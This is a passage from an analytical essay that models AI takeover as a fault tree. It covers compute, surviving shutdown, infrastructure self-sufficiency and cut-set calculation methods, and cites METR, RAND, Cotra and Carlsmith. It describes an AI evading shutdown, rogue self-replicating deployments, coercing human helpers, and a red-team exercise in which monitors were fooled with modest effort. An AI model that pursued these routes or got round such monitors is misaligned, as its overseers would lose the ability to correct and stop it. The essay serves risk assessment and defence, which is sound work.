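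Partial success may also be worth more than the success probabilities suggest, because an AI that expects to fail may not try. Sotala reports a simple model in which an AI attacks if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation),

where P is its chance of success and U is how much it values each outcome. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it values success at 100, failure at 0 and cooperation at 5. It will then attack whenever its chance is above 5%. In the full example tree the chance is 6.1%, so it attacks. If the defender closes the best compute route, the chance falls to 3.4% and the AI cooperates. Closing that one route has cut the chance of a successful attempt by less than half, but it has prevented the attempt altogether.

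An AI with different values might attack despite poor odds. Sotala describes desperate AIs that do so because they expect to do even worse by waiting. Having many routes also makes an AI's scruples less likely to stop it. An AI that dislikes lying might refuse a plan that depends on deception, but Carlsmith observes that if it has enough ways to win, it can probably find one it doesn't mind.

For these reasons, Carlsmith is most hopeful about option control for AIs that are not yet superintelligent. People are more likely to anticipate these AIs' plans, or at least notice them in time, and could use the AIs' work to prepare for stronger systems. He advises scepticism about any approach that depends on closing off a full superintelligence's options, unless people already have trustworthy, better-than-human AI helpers.

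## Required stages: compute, surviving shutdown, and infrastructure

Even if a defender cannot block every route, the AI may still fail at a stage that every plan requires. In the example tree, which uses illustrative numbers, the AI has a nearly even chance at two of the three required stages, but its overall chance of success is 6.1%.

### What a required stage is worth

It is tempting to conclude that a long list of requirements makes takeover unlikely, but the length of the list matters much less than how hard the items are. An AI with a 90% chance at each of ten independent stages completes all ten with probability

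0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

With a 99% chance at each, it completes them all about 90% of the time.

| Chance at each stage | 3 stages | 10 stages | 30 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.1% | one in a billion |
| 0.9 | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 90% | 74% |

A list would need 27 stages at 0.9 each, or about 280 at 0.99, to bring the product down to 6.1%. The example tree reaches that figure with three stages because all three are hard. A single hard stage can keep the product low, since the product can never exceed the smallest probability in it. For example, if the AI has a 99% chance at each of nine stages and a 5% chance at the tenth, it succeeds about 4.6% of the time.

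A stage also has to be hard for the particular AI making the attempt, so required stages that look very reassuring with one generation of AI can give little protection against the next. Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance at each of ten stages and its successor has a 0.9 chance. Success at each stage is less than twice as likely, but the chance of completing all ten rises from about 0.1% to 35%.

Splitting a stage into smaller steps should not by itself lower the estimated probability of takeover. Suppose an analyst splits evading shutdown, estimated at 0.44, into surviving the first attempt to switch the AI off and surviving every later attempt given that it survived the first. The two probabilities must still multiply to 0.44, as 0.8 and 0.55 do. If the analyst instead guesses 0.5 for each step, the estimate for the stage falls to 0.25 without any new evidence.

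Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes a published list of required stages in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They looked at nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

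The team thought that people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. It could not rule out pandemics or deliberate, extreme warming. Even so, a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The AI would therefore have to keep working towards extinction after society had collapsed. Vermeer lists four things it would need:

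- It sets out to cause extinction.
- It controls the physical systems that create the threat.
- It persuades people to help, and hides what it is doing for long enough.
- It can carry on without people to support it.

If any of the four is missing, the attempt fails. But Vermeer gives no probabilities for them and thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. The list is good evidence that extinction would be difficult to cause, but much weaker evidence that takeover would be difficult, because an AI could hold lasting control over living people.

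### Compute

Every takeover plan requires compute, because an AI needs hardware to run on. The AI starts out on hardware owned by its developer or a customer, who can turn it off or assign it other work. To complete this stage, the AI needs enough hardware that it can use for its own purposes.

How much hardware an AI needs depends partly on its size. Suppose a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, fill 5 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy would take at least 63 chips, or eight servers with eight chips each. The chips also need fast connections to one another, and the model would run very slowly, if at all, if each chip were in a different building. Eight such servers are a tiny part of a large data centre, but far more than an ordinary office has.

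A few copies of an AI may not be enough to take over the world. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky estimates how many copies of an AI its makers could run if it were no more capable than a person working remotely. Karnofsky assumes that the AI arrives around 2036 and takes far less computing power to run than to train. On those assumptions, the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to perhaps 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Even 1% of that computing power could run several million.

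A less capable AI needs to run more copies of itself, which takes more hardware. A superintelligence might need only a few servers, but a human-level AI would probably need something on the scale of the data centre that trained it, which would be much harder to use without anyone noticing.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some of the relevant skills with RepliBench, a set of tasks that an AI would have to do to copy itself without human help. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting a model's weights, copying them onto new computers, and staying on those computers. In the first round, in 2025, the five models tested could do many of these things, including setting up rented cloud computers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to make their copies last.

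Each RepliBench task tests one component in a contained environment, often with a simulated version of an outside service. UK AISI reasons that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate by itself, while a model that can do them all still might not manage the whole process. This follows from the AND-node, since every component must succeed. A model that succeeds 80% of the time in each of four independent areas succeeds in all four only 41% of the time, even if no real company tries to stop it.

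Results from the third quarter of 2025 showed improvement in several of the component skills, though UK AISI again stressed that the test settings were controlled and simplified. AI systems also got better at working alone more generally. UK AISI found that their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in 2025.

An AI might also get hardware without paying for it, so payment checks alone may not keep compute out of its reach. Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter *Import AI*, reports that university and company researchers have built a prototype virus that runs downloadable AI models on the computers it takes over. But there are far fewer suitable machines for a model that needs dozens of linked chips than for a small one.

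The compute stage would be easiest if people supplied the hardware willingly. Karnofsky expects companies to run huge numbers of AIs throughout the economy because it will be profitable. A misaligned AI may then already be running on as much hardware as it needs. If the AI were certain to get enough compute, the example tree's result would double, from 6.1% to 12%. The AI would still have to keep the hardware once the hardware's owners wanted it back.

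### Surviving shutdown

As long as an AI runs on one company's machines, the company can stop it by switching off the machines or deleting the copies. The most detailed evidence on this early stage comes from the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored those models.

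METR examined whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going once the company made shutting it down a high priority. The agents could finish some software projects that would take experts weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which are the skills an AI needs to survive attempts to stop it.

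In early 2026, an AI might have gained some unauthorised use of its developer's hardware but then failed at the next stage, surviving shutdown. METR predicted that rogue deployments would become substantially more robust within months, so the result is a poor guide to later models.

Some defences were also weaker than they looked. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR thought monitoring was likely to work on the models of the time because those models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. It would offer much less protection against a model that could plan without writing anything down.

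Companies also had some influence over the evidence. They could redact private information or withdraw from the study without any announcement, but they had no right to approve the published report.

Shutting down an AI becomes much harder once copies have spread beyond one company. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines the extreme case, in which an AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. It cites METR's 2024 "rogue replication" threat model, among other sources, for the idea that an AI might copy itself across the internet and coordinate the copies. The paper considers three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly, alone and with worldwide effect.

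The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. The walls of a data centre might protect the computers inside even if the power grid failed, and other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

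A second possibility is to shut down the internet, which would make it harder for the copies to spread and work together, but the internet has no central off switch. The United States would have the best chance by targeting the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its main servers have their headquarters there. But stored records would keep most of the system working for about a day. After that, people would probably suffer more than the AI, which could use the numerical addresses directly.

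Blocking the routes that internet traffic takes would require control over most of the large network providers, many of them abroad. Cutting the physical connections would be even harder, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling a few of the most important ones could disrupt most traffic, but some of it would take other routes.

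Finance, public safety, traffic control and the armed forces all rely on the internet, so shutting it down for long would do enormous damage. A shutdown would contain the AI, but people would still have to find and delete its copies, and organise the search without the internet.

The last option is to use other software against the AI. One program might multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs, while another might find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative. A program restricted enough for people to trust might be too limited to defeat the AI. But people could run it on whole data centres, while the AI might have only the machines it could take over.

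Vermeer doubts that any of the three would be reliable and concludes that people should concentrate on preventing such a crisis. However, a spread-out AI might still be stoppable. The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which could work well if many governments acted together. Its scenario also involves an AI that may already be able to function without human maintainers. An AI that still relied on power stations run by people would be much more exposed.

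People also have to realise that they need to act. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack. RAND did not tell them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second turn, about a week later in the game. The exercise identified attribution, working out who was behind the attack, as a key need. A week's delay could matter a great deal if the agents were still spreading. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) advises developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment measures.

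An AI might survive even if people knew where its servers were. The Cold Takes post describes a scenario in which AIs operate from property owned by human allies, so the authorities have no obvious reason to raid it. Later the AIs might have enough weapons that governments would hesitate to attack them, as governments hesitate to attack many small countries today.

The evidence from METR and RAND is consistent if the difficulty of this stage depends on timing. Shutdown is easy while the AI runs only in one company's data centre, but extremely difficult once copies have spread worldwide. A single figure such as the example tree's 0.44 has to average over both situations, so earlier detection could lower it even if people got no better at dealing with copies that had already spread.

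### Infrastructure

Even an AI that nobody can switch off needs electricity to run. In the example tree, it therefore has to control physical systems that can keep it running without human help.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defines a "self-sufficient AI population" as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supplies and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

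To stay switched on, the AIs would need robots to repair the power system and the buildings that house their chips, and eventually to replace both. At first they could run more copies of themselves by making their software more efficient. After that they would need more hardware, so they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, and build more data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would have to deal with shortages and dangers such as geomagnetic storms, and Cotra thinks this would require science well beyond today's.

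Intelligence alone would not meet this standard. An AI might know how to run a power station with robots and still fail because people do the work there and nobody has installed the robots. Cotra thinks companies will automate quickly once they can, since it will make production faster and cheaper, and that regulation and physical bottlenecks are unlikely to delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

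In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, disagree about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median is 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that the main reason humanoid robots aren't very useful yet is that their software isn't good enough, and software can improve quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can move very precisely, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot that has to go back to the factory every week is of little use. Even with a good prototype, Lee expects it would take 10 to 20 years to produce the hundreds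 of millions of cheap, repairable robots that could replace people.

Lee also wonders whether AIs would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, Lee thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to get the factories working again, because so much depends on unwritten knowledge about particular machines. Cotra replies that companies have good reasons to train AIs on this kind of knowledge. A very capable AI might also work it out by reading and experimenting, doing the job badly at first, then improving.

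As an alternative to robots, Cotra suggests that superintelligent AIs could direct laboratory work to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AIs would probably find some solution, but thinks a different kind of technology might take decades to develop.

These are forecasts, and few direct measurements exist to check them against. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and would like researchers to map the whole production chain and track how that number falls. Based on the evidence, infrastructure looks like the hardest of the three stages for an AI in the next few years, though nobody has measured how hard it is.

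The number of people needed may also fall more slowly than the amount of human work. Lee expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, somebody still has to be at that mine. Many such jobs around the world would require far more than a few thousand people.

In a separate post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes how the need for people could shrink in three steps. An industry reaches "adequacy" when its machines can produce at least something without any people. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the industry more than removing the people. At "supremacy", the industry would produce more without people than with them. Cotra thinks that by the time AI production reached supremacy, AI systems could trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

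An AI with no opponents could get by even if it produced new chips a hundred times more slowly than people do now. It might start with the solar panels, chips and robots that people had left behind, and rebuild gradually. But this works only if the remaining hardware lasts long enough and nobody interferes. If people could still fight back, they could easily wear down an AI that was barely able to maintain itself.

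### Stages that can wait

How much of an obstacle the infrastructure stage is depends on when the AI has to complete it. An AI might seize control while people still run the power stations, and replace those workers later. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep robust control while still relying on people for important physical work.

Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability, and plausible political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. This definition does not require doing without human workers. The paper proposes asking what materials each pathway needs and how long the actor would have to control the AI before the advantage was secure. For example, a plan that takes a few days cannot depend on building a chip factory first.

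However, Cotra points out that if the AI's decisive move would kill everyone, the AI would have to be self-sufficient beforehand, or it would destroy itself too. The fourth item on Vermeer's list, carrying on without people, is therefore a much firmer requirement for extinction than for control.

Human help could also make the earlier stages easier. People might rent servers for the AI or protect it from the authorities because it had paid, deceived or threatened them. Their help wouldn't remove the requirement, since the AI would still have to find and keep them, but the difficulty depends heavily on how many it needs. Cotra worries that once a few thousand people could sustain the AI, a small number of willing or coerced helpers could become important in a takeover. If it needed tens of millions, the AI would have to govern something like a country.

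Those workers might not need much expertise. Lee thinks an AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do all of their jobs, but hopes people would refuse. Whether they could refuse would depend on how well they could organise without the AI finding out, and on what it could do to them if they stopped work.

In the example tree, if the AI postpones infrastructure, the probability of reaching the root stays at 6.1% as long as the probability of that stage stays at 0.28. But the AI completes the first two stages in 22% of attempts. If those stages were enough to take temporary control, nearly 16% of all attempts would end with the AI taking control and then losing it. These attempts don't reach the root, but they could still be disastrous for people.

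But the probability of completing the last stage might not stay at 0.28. An AI that already controlled governments and factories could order people to build the robots that would replace them. If this raised the probability to 0.8, the overall result would rise from 6.1% to about 17%. The tree should use the AI's chance of controlling infrastructure given everything it has already achieved, which may be much higher than its chance today.

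Waiting is also risky for the AI, because people could take back control while it still needs them. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 10% chance of doing so each year. The AI would then have an 81% chance of keeping control for two years, about 35% for ten years, and about 0.5% for 50 years, which is Lee's median for self-sufficiency. If people had a 1% chance each year, the AI would have about a 61% chance of keeping control for 50 years.

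A constant yearly chance is probably too simple, because the AI would be trying to make resistance harder and could put far more effort into robots than companies do now. Even so, the calculation shows why Cotra's and Lee's forecasts matter for an AI that seizes control early. Being able to withdraw their labour would give people little protection if the AI needed them for only two more years, but they might have many chances to stop it if it needed them for decades and they could still act together.

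Cotra warns against waiting until AI is obviously self-sufficient before adopting control measures. An AI that can postpone the infrastructure stage might try to take over long before then, and people would have to stop it at the compute or shutdown stage.

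## From nodes to complete plans: minimal cut sets

The example tree has seven steps across three stages. To reach the root, an AI needs a complete plan, with one step from each stage, so one or two steps are never enough. A list of every complete plan contains the same logic as the tree but makes unexpectedly short plans easier to notice.

### Listing every plan

Reliability engineers often make this list with a procedure called MOCUS, short for "method of obtaining cut sets". Rauzy (2003), in *Toward an efficient implementation of the MOCUS algorithm*, credits it to Fussell and Vesely, who proposed it in 1972. It works down from the root:

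1. Write the root on a line.
2. Wherever a line contains an AND-node, replace the node with all its branches, on the same line.
3. Wherever a line contains an OR-node, copy the line once for each branch and put one branch in each copy.
4. When only steps are left, cross out any repeats within a line.
5. Delete any line that contains all the steps of another line.

The remaining lines are the minimal cut sets. The deletions are safe because any plan that contains a shorter plan includes at least one unnecessary step.

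Call the example tree's compute routes C1, C2 and C3, its shutdown routes S1 and S2, and its infrastructure routes I1 and I2, each numbered from most to least likely. The root is an AND-node, so the first line becomes "compute, shutdown, infrastructure". Compute is an OR-node with three branches, which makes three lines:

- C1, shutdown, infrastructure
- C2, shutdown, infrastructure
- C3, shutdown, infrastructure

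Splitting shutdown turns these into six lines, and splitting infrastructure turns the six into twelve. No line contains another, so there is nothing to delete. Multiplying the illustrative probabilities along each line gives the chance that all three of its steps succeed:

| Compute and shutdown steps | With I1 | With I2 |
|---|---|---|
| C1, S1 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| C1, S2 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| C2, S1 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
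| C2, S2 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| C3, S1 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| C3, S2 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The best single plan succeeds 1.8% of the time, against 6.1% for an AI that may try every route.

### Finding the blocking sets

The same procedure also finds the defender's blocking sets. To stop an attacker, the defender must prevent every branch of an OR-node but only one branch of an AND-node. The analyst therefore changes every AND to an OR and vice versa, then runs MOCUS on the result, which engineers call the dual tree. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) uses this swap to turn a search for minimal path sets, the engineers' name for blocking sets, into a search for minimal cut sets.

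In the dual of the example tree, the root splits into three lines straight away, and the routes to each stage stay together on one line:

- C1, C2, C3
- S1, S2
- I1, I2

A defender who closes every step in any one of these sets stops all twelve plans, even if every other step stays open. This counts against the simplest version of the weakest-link claim.

A tree can also have more blocking sets than plans. *BFL* (2022), which presents a logic for querying fault trees, gives an example with two minimal cut sets of two events each. The example has four minimal path sets, one for each way to choose one event from each pair.

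The number of plans is a poor guide to how much work the defender has. Blocking nine ways to gain autonomy would stop all 81 pairs in Sotala's table, but if an attacker has only ten two-step plans with no steps in common, the defender has to block ten steps, one from each plan.

### Adding up overlapping plans

The twelve probabilities in the table add up to 9.0%, which is more than the correct 6.1%, just as adding up the routes into the safe gave too high a figure. Engineers call this sum the rare-event approximation, and it does little harm when failures are rare. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, also describes a tighter upper limit, due to Esary and Proschan, which treats the plans as independent routes under one large OR-node:

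P(root) ≤ 1 − (1 − Q₁) × (1 − Q₂) × … × (1 − Qₘ),

where Q₁ to Qₘ are the probabilities of the m plans. For the example tree this gives 8.6%, which is still too high because the plans share steps. The plans C1, S1, I1 and C1, S1, I2 differ only in their last step. Both work if four steps succeed, which has a probability of 0.0018. If the plans had no steps in common, the probability that both worked would be 0.018 × 0.009, or about 0.00016. Successes therefore tend to fall in the same attempts, and fewer attempts succeed overall.

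The exact probability that at least one plan works can be calculated by adding the probabilities of the individual plans, subtracting the probability that both plans work for each pair, adding back the triples, and so on. With twelve plans this formula has 4,095 terms, so it is impractical for a large tree.

The approximations are least accurate when the steps are likely to succeed. *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2026) describes this problem in studies of nuclear plants. In a strong earthquake, many components have a high chance of failing and the same components appear in many cut sets, so both approximations can greatly overstate the danger. A takeover tree with step probabilities of 0.1 to 0.3 is more like the earthquake case than an ordinary equipment fault.

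### One step that serves two stages

Adding up the probabilities of individual plans overestimates the probability of takeover. Underestimating it is more dangerous for a defender, and this can happen when they multiply the probabilities of the stages.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* advises engineers to design systems so that AND-gates appear as close to the top of the tree as possible, to eliminate single events that cause the whole failure. It gives the family car as a counterexample, since many single faults will stop it. But an AND-gate at the top guarantees protection against single events only if no step appears under all of its branches.

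Suppose a root has two required stages with one step in common, as in Budde and colleagues' small example:

(x or a) AND (x or b),

where x has a probability of 0.3, and a and b each have 0.2. Each stage has a probability of 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44, so multiplying the stages gives 0.44 × 0.44, or 19.4%.

MOCUS produces four lines: x and x, x and b, a and x, and a and b. Crossing out the repeat reduces "x and x" to x alone. The two lines that pair x with another step now contain a shorter plan, so the analyst deletes them. Two plans remain, x by itself and a together with b. The attacker succeeds if x works, or if x fails and both other steps work:

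0.3 + (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.328.

The true probability is 32.8%, about 1.7 times the product of the two stages' probabilities. Step x is a complete plan by itself, but someone who glanced at the tree would see two required stages and might conclude that no single step was enough.

*A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives an example with the same structure. An intruder must pass a turnstile and then a locked door to enter an office. A forged badge costs $100 and opens both. Without the badge, the intruder can distract the guard at the turnstile for $30 and then follow an employee through the door for $80. Choosing the cheapest option at each stage therefore costs $110, which is $10 more than the badge.

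They point out that $110 is the right answer if the tree is read to mean that the intruder must forge a new badge for the door. The analyst therefore has to decide whether one success counts at both stages. In the abstract example, 19.4% would be correct if the attacker had to achieve x separately for each stage and the two attempts were independent.

Takeover stages could easily overlap in this way. An ally who owned a data centre and refused to switch it off might provide both compute and some protection from shutdown. Suppose C1 and S1 in the example tree were the same step, still with a probability of 0.3. MOCUS would then leave six plans instead of twelve, and two of them would have only two steps. The best plan's chance of success would rise from 1.8% to 6%, and the overall chance from 6.1% to 9.5%, although no step had become easier.

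A shared step under an OR-node has the opposite effect. If the root is (x and a) OR (x and b), with the same probabilities, the ordinary OR rule gives 11.6% but the true figure is 10.8%. The second route is less useful as a backup because it fails whenever x does.

People also miss one-step plans for simpler reasons. The handbook describes an exercise, often given to students, in which a pressure tank can burst if its pump runs too long. The students' most common mistake was to jump straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch, so they missed a relay whose failure alone would burst the tank. By the handbook's figures, that relay accounts for 86% of the total probability of a burst.

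### Why shared steps make calculation hard

If no step appears twice, a computer can work up the tree and visit each node once, so doubling the size of the tree roughly doubles the work. When stages share steps, their probabilities aren't enough to calculate the probability of the node above, because the calculation also has to track which steps made each stage succeed.

*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga) proves that even finding the plan with the fewest steps is NP-hard for trees with shared steps. A fast method for every such tree could therefore also be used to solve a large family of difficult problems quickly. The proof translates logic puzzles into attack trees.

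One such translation starts with a puzzle that asks whether some setting of a row of switches satisfies a list of conditions, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 4 is off". Each switch becomes two possible steps in the tree, "on" and "off". The root requires at least one of the two steps for every switch, and at least one step that meets each condition. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some plan uses only one step per switch, so a method that always found the shortest plan quickly could also solve these puzzles quickly.

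Probabilities are hard to calculate even for trees with a simple layout. *A Dichotomy Theorem for Polynomial Evaluation* (Briquel and Koiran, 2009) covers formulas that include long versions of the example with x, a and b, in which an AND joins many two-way ORs and the same step can appear in several ORs. Counting the combinations of steps that reach the root of such a tree is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. If every step has a probability of 0.5, the chance of reaching the root is this count divided by the number of possible combinations, so calculating the probability is at least as hard as counting.

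These results are about the worst cases among large trees. A tree with seven steps has only 128 combinations of success and failure, which a computer could check instantly, while a tree with a hundred steps has about 10³⁰.

Some measures are also easy to calculate when branches share steps. One example is the least skill an attacker needs. A plan requires as much skill as its hardest step, so counting that step twice doesn't change the result. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that working up the tree still gives the right answer for measures like this.

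### Binary decision diagrams

Many modern programs handle shared steps with a binary decision diagram, or BDD. It works like a flow chart that asks about one step at a time. Each node has one exit for "this step succeeds" and another for "this step fails", and every path ends at 1 if the attacker reaches the root or at 0 if not. The calculation uses a rule called the Shannon decomposition. For any step x,

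P(root) = P(x) × P(root given that x succeeds) + (1 − P(x)) × P(root given that x fails).

In the example with x, a and b, the diagram starts at x. If x succeeds, the path goes straight to 1. If x fails, the path goes to a, and if a succeeds, it goes on to b. The result is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.04, or 32.8% again. No path includes x twice, so the calculation can't count it twice.

A flow chart that branched at every question would quickly become very large. A BDD stays smaller by merging nodes whenever the remaining questions are the same. In the example tree, once the AI has compute, it doesn't matter which route provided it, so C1, C2 and C3 can all lead to the same question about S1. The diagram needs only seven nodes, one for each step. Calculating backward from the end gives a chance of success of 0.28 for an AI that has only infrastructure left to complete, 0.123 for one that has compute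 but nothing else, and 0.061 at the start.

The order of the questions can greatly affect the diagram's size. For an attacker with ten separate two-step plans, the diagram needs 20 nodes if it covers both steps of one plan before moving to the next. It needs 2,046 if it covers the first step of all ten plans and then all the second steps, because the remaining questions depend on which of the first steps succeeded. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so programs rely on rules of thumb. Even with the best order, some trees produce diagrams that grow exponentially with the number of steps.

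Programs can also save work by finding modules, which are parts of the tree that share no steps with the rest. They calculate each module's probability separately and replace the module with a single step of that probability. If C1 and S1 were the same step, infrastructure would still be a module, and the program could treat it as one step with a probability of 0.28.

### How large a tree can be

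In *BDDs Strike Back*, Basgöze, Volk and colleagues (2022) tested three programs on 215 fault trees, the largest with 1,567 bottom events. Trees drawn from real sprinkler systems, railway stations and waterway locks took less than a second each. The largest diagrams the programs could analyse had more than a million nodes. Calculating the probability of the root was much faster than listing the minimal cut sets, so an analyst who wants only that probability may not need the list.

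Other researchers have extended BDDs to more complicated questions. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) replaced each exact probability with a range extending 20% either side of it, and analysed 125 random trees with an average of 239 nodes, generally in under three seconds each. Using ranges could be useful for takeover trees, though the uncertainty there is much greater than 20%. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) handled trees of up to 325 nodes that include the defender's actions as well as the attacker's.

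The number of steps in a tree doesn't reliably predict how hard it will be to analyze. *Hybrid Fault Tree Analysis in SCRAM++* (Afshan, Bodda and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on nine artificial trees with 100 to 3,000 bottom events. An ordinary BDD program failed on a tree with 1,500 events but finished one with 2,000. The paper's own method, which splits a tree into modules and chooses an algorithm for each, completed all nine. It was 54,000 times as fast as MOCUS on a tree with 2,300 events, but only twice as fast on one with 2,500.

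Industrial programs often combine exact and approximate methods. Bäckström and colleagues describe one that uses a BDD for the most important cut sets and the simpler upper limit for the rest. If the BDD grows too large for memory, the program uses the upper limit for more of the cut sets, which makes the result somewhat less accurate.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues found no efficient general method for trees that have both shared steps and AND-nodes whose branches must succeed in a fixed order, and left finding one as an open problem. A realistic takeover tree might well have both features.

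Computing power is unlikely to limit models of AI takeover for now. The largest group of bottom nodes in Barrett and Baum's model has 30, far fewer than programs for finding minimal cut sets can handle. But a program can recognise a shared step only if it has the same name everywhere it appears. If one analyst writes "friendly data centre owner" under compute and another writes "host who refuses to switch off" under shutdown, the program will treat them as two independent steps and multiply their probabilities.

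## Whether one undefended route is enough

In the example tree, a defender who closes both infrastructure steps stops every plan, even if the other five steps stay open. This seems to contradict the weakest-link claim that one gap anywhere is enough for an attack to succeed. People who make that claim either have a different tree in mind or mean something different by a gap.

### The claim in its holders' words

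In a 2025 post, the Existential Risk Observatory asked whether friendly AI could protect people against hostile AI. It argued that attackers have often had the advantage in the past because defenders have to protect every weak point, while an attacker has to get through only one. It called this the "many-to-one" problem.

According to the post's "single domain theorem", the whole defence fails if the attacker wins in any one domain that is sufficient for takeover. Possible domains include hacking, manipulating people and inventing new technology. The theorem is true by definition, because a domain is "sufficient for takeover" only if winning in it reaches the root of the tree. Sceptics doubt that any such domain exists.

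The Observatory's own example is an AI that escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do it again. Defenders could stop this plan at any step. In a longer invented case, a misaligned AI finds an undefended opening but still fails. It passes its safety tests, hides copies of itself and gets into the control systems of partner companies' warehouses, but security monitoring then picks up the pattern and people shut the AI down.

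*Michael Thiessen's Shortform* makes a similar argument about an AI guarding a house. The AI can't simply wait for an attack, because a hostile AI might cut off the power from somewhere else, so a complete defence might require control of much of the world. This is a problem for a guard working alone, but less of one if the power company has guards too.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI, argues in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that an AI that is good at science could have many advantages over people, such as speed, any one of which would be enough for it to outperform them quickly. This is easily confused with the weakest-link claim, but it is an OR over sources of ability. A faster or cleverer AI would have a better chance at most steps in a takeover tree, but it might still have to complete a step at every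 stage.

### Conjunctive and disjunctive models

People often describe the wider dispute as one between two kinds of risk model. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a conjunctive model as one in which a disaster requires several conditions to all hold, and a disjunctive model as one in which any one of several conditions is enough. The page cites Carlsmith's work as an example of a conjunctive model and a post by Nate Soares of MIRI as an example of a disjunctive one, though both cover far more than a takeover attempt.

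Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six premises about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

- People can build, and afford, capable AI systems that plan strategically: 65%
- There are strong incentives to build them: 80%
- It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use: 40%
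- Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%
- This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity: 40%
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%

The product of the six premises' probabilities is about 5%, though by May 2022 Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen above 10%. Only the fifth premise covers what a takeover tree covers. If it were certain, the product would still be only 13%, because the other five premises would also have to hold. Carlsmith regards the product as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six.

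In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2022) instead listed what human survival requires. The state of the world has to allow someone to use advanced AI safely, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment in time, and the organisations that build the AI have to act well under pressure. Each of these has further requirements, such as researchers noticing every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

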